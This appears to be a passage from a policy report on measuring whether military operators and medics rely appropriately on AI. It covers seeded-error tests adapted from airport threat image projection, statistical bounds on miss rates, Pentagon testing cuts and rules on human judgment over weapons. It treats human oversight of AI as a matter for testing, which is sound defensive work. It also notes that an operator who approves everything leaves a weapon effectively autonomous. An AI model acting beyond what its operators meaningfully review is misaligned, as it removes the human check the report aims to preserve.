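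For the part that depends on values, a program can first measure the share of decisions that break law or protocol, including the Geneva Convention's rule on the order of treatment. It should report this share separately from people's preferences, because averaging the two could let a high delegation score offset an algorithm's unlawful choices.

Compliance is hard to measure when the rule is vague. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, and warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A program should therefore write down which decisions break the rules before seeing what the software or the medics choose.

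Researchers can also check consistency by presenting the same scenario twice and changing only a detail that should not matter, such as a patient's nationality. If the order of treatment changes in 10 of 50 pairs, nationality has affected a fifth of the decisions, assuming the choices are otherwise stable. This test reveals favoritism without requiring agreement on the best order. But consistent decisions can still be bad, since software that always prioritized the first patient on the list would pass.

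A panel of experts can judge decisions that written rules don't settle. The experts should work separately, without knowing whether a person or a machine made each decision. They should judge whether the decision is acceptable rather than whether they would have made it themselves. Otherwise, the panel may reward decision-makers for sharing its preferences. Agreement is a particular problem because, as Park and colleagues note from earlier research, people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

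High agreement among panelists can also mislead. If two experts each approve 90% of decisions at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two experts who agree on 82% of those decisions have a kappa of zero, while two who agree on 91% have a kappa of 0.5. A high kappa shows that the experts apply a similar standard, but they could still share a bias.

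A program can also test whether people notice violations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to spotting unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Researchers could plant decisions that clearly break a rule (a type of seeded error) among acceptable ones, then record which decisions a reviewer flags.

Suppose 10 of 100 decisions break a rule. An attentive reviewer flags eight of them, along with nine acceptable decisions, and so judges 89 of the 100 correctly. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it judges 90 correctly, so accuracy ranks the inattentive reviewer higher. Detection rate correctly ranks the attentive reviewer higher, at 80% versus zero, but a program must count false alarms too, since a reviewer could catch every violation by flagging all 100 decisions.

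## How could a defense program be judged on appropriate reliance?

A defense program could keep recording how much people delegate to AI, but base funding decisions on whether they catch its mistakes and whether results improve. Much of what this requires already exists. Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted errors, and the Pentagon has an independent office for testing weapons. But that office has lost most of its staff, and the Pentagon's main rule on human judgment over weapons does not define how much judgment is enough.

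### New targets for In the Moment

DARPA wanted triage professionals' preference for aligned software to rise from 60% to 80% or 85%. The table below illustrates what the agency could ask for instead. The figures are invented, and a real program would need medical and legal advice to set its own before testing began.

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medics who choose the aligned algorithm, the baseline or neither | Report only | Report only | Diagnosis |
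| Seeded errors that medics catch | 70% | 90% | Funding |
| Sound recommendations that medics reject | At most 15% | At most 10% | Funding |
| Medics who refuse to delegate to software that breaks triage rules | 80% | 95% | Funding |
| Medics who delegate to lawful software that outperforms them | 60% | 80% | Funding |
| Survival of simulated casualties | Better than medics alone | At least equal to the better of medics alone and software alone | Funding |

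Medics' delegation preferences can still help researchers find problems. If medics reject software that saves more simulated patients than they do, researchers can interview them to find out why. If they prefer software that saves fewer, they may be trusting it for the wrong reasons. Letting medics choose neither algorithm would also show how many would rather make the decision themselves.

Testers would have to seed errors differently depending on whether a medic reviews each case. If the medic does, they can plant a wrong recommendation. But if the software is meant to act alone, as DARPA intends, the medic can only catch a fault before delegating. Testers could show the medic a record of past decisions in which the software repeatedly misses one type of injury, then see whether the medic keeps those cases instead of delegating them.

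To test refusal, researchers could tune an algorithm to treat the medic's own comrades ahead of enemy prisoners with worse wounds, and mix it with lawful algorithms. A medic's preference for the unlawful algorithm could raise the program's score under DARPA's targets but would lower it under these targets. The row on lawful software is necessary because without it, a medic who refused to delegate anything would get a perfect score for refusal.

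Testers can measure outcomes with simulated casualties because they know each patient's injuries and can estimate who would survive. Real patients are the better test in principle, but their survival also depends on their wounds, the evacuation and the surgeon. If software raised survival from 90% to 92%, detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,200 patients with the software and 3,200 without it, far more than a 24-month research phase is likely to supply.

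### Planted threats at the airport

X-ray machines at many airports sometimes add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. If the screener notices the threat and presses a button, the machine displays a message that the threat was false. If the screener lets the bag through, it displays a message that they missed the threat. The machine records each hit and miss, so managers can learn which screeners miss threats and which kinds they miss.

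These records can also show whether training works. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007), in *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of X-ray screeners*, found that screeners who had trained on a computer detected more of the false threats during their normal work. They improved even on items they had not trained on.

Planting threats may also help screeners stay alert, because people often miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*) found that volunteers in a laboratory search task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If planted threats do keep screeners alert, their scores measure detection only while the airport plants threats, and detection could fall if it stopped.

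The method has not made checkpoints secure. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered whole checkpoints, including body scanners and hand searches, so the failures did not necessarily happen at the X-ray machine. Results like these are why a program also needs outsiders to test the whole operation.

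Baggage screeners look for threats themselves, while an analyst using AI often has to judge the machine's conclusion. An armed force could adapt the method as follows:

1. Testers collect past cases in which investigators later established the right answer.
2. They change the AI's recommendation in some of them, leaving enough evidence on the screen for a careful person to notice.
3. They mix these cases with the analyst's ordinary work.
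4. The software records the analyst's decision, blocks any action on the planted case and reveals the error.

Testers should plant several kinds of error, because an analyst who notices a wrong label may not notice a missing alert. They could also plant old data. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the 2026 war after labeling it a military facility, reportedly because their data were outdated. A test case could pair an old military label with a recent image of a playground, to see whether the analyst opens the image and acts on it.

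Planting errors during real operations can be dangerous. An air-defense crew that has seen many false missiles might mistake a real one for a test, and if the software failed to block a planted target, someone could be killed. Armed forces should therefore limit planted errors in real operations to work that isn't urgent, such as reviewing the next day's targets, and test air-defense crews in simulators.

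### How many trials are enough?

The three-person crew of a simulator might catch every planted error in a week of testing and still miss errors in combat. If people miss none of n planted errors, the highest miss rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 256 independent trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3/256, or about 1.2%. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, or about 4,700 with a single miss.

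The number 256 is also how many observations CACI's team analyzed in its main triage experiment, but they came from 64 people who each contributed four. Repeated answers from one person add less information than answers from different people, because someone who overlooks one error is likely to overlook similar ones. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that a test is worth is:

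effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that ρ is 0.5 and that nobody misses an error.

| Test | Total trials | Effective trials | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 people, 1 trial each | 256 | 256 | 1.2% |
| 64 people, 4 trials each | 256 | 102 | 2.9% |
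| 64 people, 47 trials each | 3,008 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 3,000 people, 1 trial each | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Running nearly twelve times as many trials with the same 64 people barely lowers the bound. Under this assumption, those people can supply at most 128 effective trials (64/0.5), so a program that needs a low bound must recruit more people. Reusing the same few scenarios causes a similar problem. Researchers also can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, so they would have to take it from earlier tests that had some.

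Whether 0.1% is necessary depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many decisions people make. Suppose analysts review 13,000 proposed targets, about as many as the military struck in 38 days with Maven's help, and the AI is wrong about 5% of them. Analysts would approve about eight wrong targets if they missed 1.2% of the AI's 650 errors, and 195 if they missed 30%.

A miss rate as high as 30% is easy to detect. If people miss 30 of 100 independent planted errors, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. Testers can often stop sooner. If a program promises a miss rate of 10% and people miss eight of the first 20 errors, the chance of a result that bad would be less than one in 2,000 if the promise were true. People in many experiments failed to catch a large share of wrong advice, so testers would probably learn a lot from small tests before anyone needed to run 3,000 trials.

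### Who would run the tests?

In a DARPA program, the separate testing team could plant the errors. For equipment intended for troops, developmental testers look for problems while engineers are still building it, and operational testers then check whether typical users can do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees much of the operational testing.

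The contractor should not choose the planted errors, since it could design the display to reveal only those errors. The Pentagon already applies this principle to data. Its manual for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), requires the government's test data to be independent of the data the contractor used to train the AI, as Courtney (2026) explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

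The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a February guidebook for developmental testers, says that testing in areas such as calibrated trust and human-machine teaming is critical to avoiding expensive rework. But the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published that September, says that its models and measures for such teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". A program manager who wanted to test reliance would therefore have no settled method for doing so, despite official encouragement.

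The services also lack a common standard of proof. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, found that each service decides for itself how large a sample it needs, which statistical methods are valid and how hard testers should try to defeat the AI. One service's certification has no formal standing with another. The Army could accept a test with 50 planted errors as proof that operators are vigilant, while the Navy required 3,000 for similar software.

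The fiscal 2026 defense act gave the Pentagon a way to fix this. It required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. That framework could include a minimum number of trials and a rule for counting repeated answers, as could the standard test methods that President Trump ordered in NSPM-11.

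### Cuts and waivers

The operational test office has far fewer people to oversee this work. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, and that the number later rose to 45. The reorganization also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

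*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, shows that the number of programs overseen by the Pentagon's testing office fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had canceled them, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. But Defense News reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs in the "middle tier", a faster route for buying equipment. Test officials told the GAO that the services could use that route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing.

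The officials also reported a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Knowing when to stop relying on a machine matters most while an enemy is interfering with its sensors, so this shortage would weaken the most important tests of reliance. GAO identified a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented flaws, but it identified no confirmed cases.

An office of 45 people can't plant thousands of errors in every program. It could write the rules, approve each library of planted cases and audit a sample of the results, leaving the services to run the trials. Even this would be difficult if Congress accepted the Pentagon's latest budget request, which would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

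The operational testing manual is department policy, so the waiver board that Hegseth created in January 2026 could also, in principle, excuse a program from the manual's rule on independent data or from any seeded-error test that the Pentagon added to it. The board could not waive requirements that Congress wrote into law.

### What are "appropriate levels of human judgment"?

The obvious place for a reliance test is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the 2023 revision still did not make clear which level was appropriate or who would decide.

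The vagueness is partly deliberate. American diplomats argued in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with a weapon's environment, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The article adds that it depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail. This is a good reason not to set one miss rate for every weapon, but the Pentagon could still require each program to state, before testing, what share of planted wrong targets its operators must catch under the conditions they will fight in.

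Such a test would be particularly informative for weapons that only policy keeps under human control. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to Just Security. If operators approved nearly every wrong target planted in the test, the drone would effectively be autonomous.

Testers can also draw test cases from unclear definitions. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks nearby. Once the Pentagon answered that question, testers could simulate the situation and see whether operators recalled the drones when the rule required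 it.

A better definition in Directive 3000.09 would still not apply to most of the AI discussed so far. The directive covers only weapons, so it would not cover triage software. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, a field In the Moment has expanded into. It is unclear how far it covers software that proposes targets or plans before anyone aims a weapon. Measures of reliance for those systems would have to go in another document, such as the operational testing manual.

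A defense official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That description is stricter than the directive, which covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. If the official's version is the real policy, a revised directive could state that requirement.

Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of June 5, 2026, or by early September. Three months after that deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so it is unclear whether the revision will define appropriate judgment or whether it will tighten or loosen the testing rules. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point study who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he still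 thought Congress should put the central role of human judgment into law.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, and the Senate Armed Services Committee used its version for fiscal 2027 to propose detailed rules for military AI. Liang describes the committee's text, finished on June 10, as supportive of autonomous weapons but insistent on human responsibility. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements that engineers and testers could check:

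- operators can supervise a system, intervene and shut it down;
- they receive adequate data about what it is doing;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the operational test office makes sure that it works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.

Records of the data and logic behind each target would help testers plant errors and later find out why an operator missed one. The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If testers had access to it, they could use a near miss from one unit as a planted error in tests of every other unit. Another section would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects soldiers' essential skills, which is close to the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define.

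The Senate text would write the directive's review process into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the armed services committees that this was needed because the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. A law would also protect the review from waivers by Hegseth's board. But NOTUS notes that the Senate bill doesn't say what human judgment would look like. A weapon could have a working stop button, full records and an operator who approves everything, and checking it against the bill's list of features would not reveal the operator's lack of scrutiny. The test office could detect this if it treated the operator's decisions as part of whether the weapon works.

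The House Armed Services Committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. But it would go further by extending Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, which quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". The extension could bring software like Maven under rules that now focus on weapons.

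By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. There is no public sign that a final version had become law by early December. The previous year's act did not become law until December 18, so the timing alone is little indication of whether the AI provisions will survive.

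### Cost, delay and faster enemies

If one case in 100 is a planted error, analysts have about 1% more work. Building a library of realistic cases, and replacing them before people learn to recognize them, takes more effort. Collecting 3,000 planted errors at a rate of one in 100 also means reviewing about 300,000 cases, which only a widely used system could supply. A smaller program could plant errors more often, but Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that people would then catch a larger share of them than they would in ordinary work.

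Tests can be artificial because people may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, and because testers can plant only the errors they think of. Unannounced tests reduce the first problem and a repository of real incidents reduces the second, but neither problem disappears. A high detection rate is therefore weaker evidence that operators will catch errors in the field than a low rate is that they will miss them. Operators who miss obvious errors in a calm office are unlikely to do better in combat.

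Testing does not always have to delay fielding. Courtney reports that the services' security approvals for new software routinely take three to six months, so testers could measure reliance during that time. In a separate report on weapons testing, GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing repeatedly and continuing to ask users for feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

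Hegseth's goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release leaves less time for testing. A unit could still test its staff on 100 planted errors with the old model and 100 with the new one. That would almost certainly detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 30%, but probably not one from 10% to 13%.

The hardest objection to answer is that an enemy may field similar weapons first. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that AI policy can be out of date within six months and must take account of what adversaries are doing. Hegseth accepts more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in fighting with them, and that can be the right choice. A base facing drone attacks next month may be better off with a poorly tested defense than with none. But if a crew doesn't know when to trust its weapon, the risk carries over into combat, as it did with Patriot in 2003.

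A force that needs the weapon quickly could field it with limited authority and widen that authority as evidence accumulates. For example, a new air-defense system might at first fire automatically only at small drones over open water, far from friendly aircraft, while its crews practiced harder decisions in a simulator with planted errors. If the crews completed 30 independent trials without missing a planted error, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 10%, and 300 such trials would lower it to about 1%. Commanders could set in advance the bound that crews must reach before the system operates near friendly aircraft, and a much lower bound for operating near airliners.
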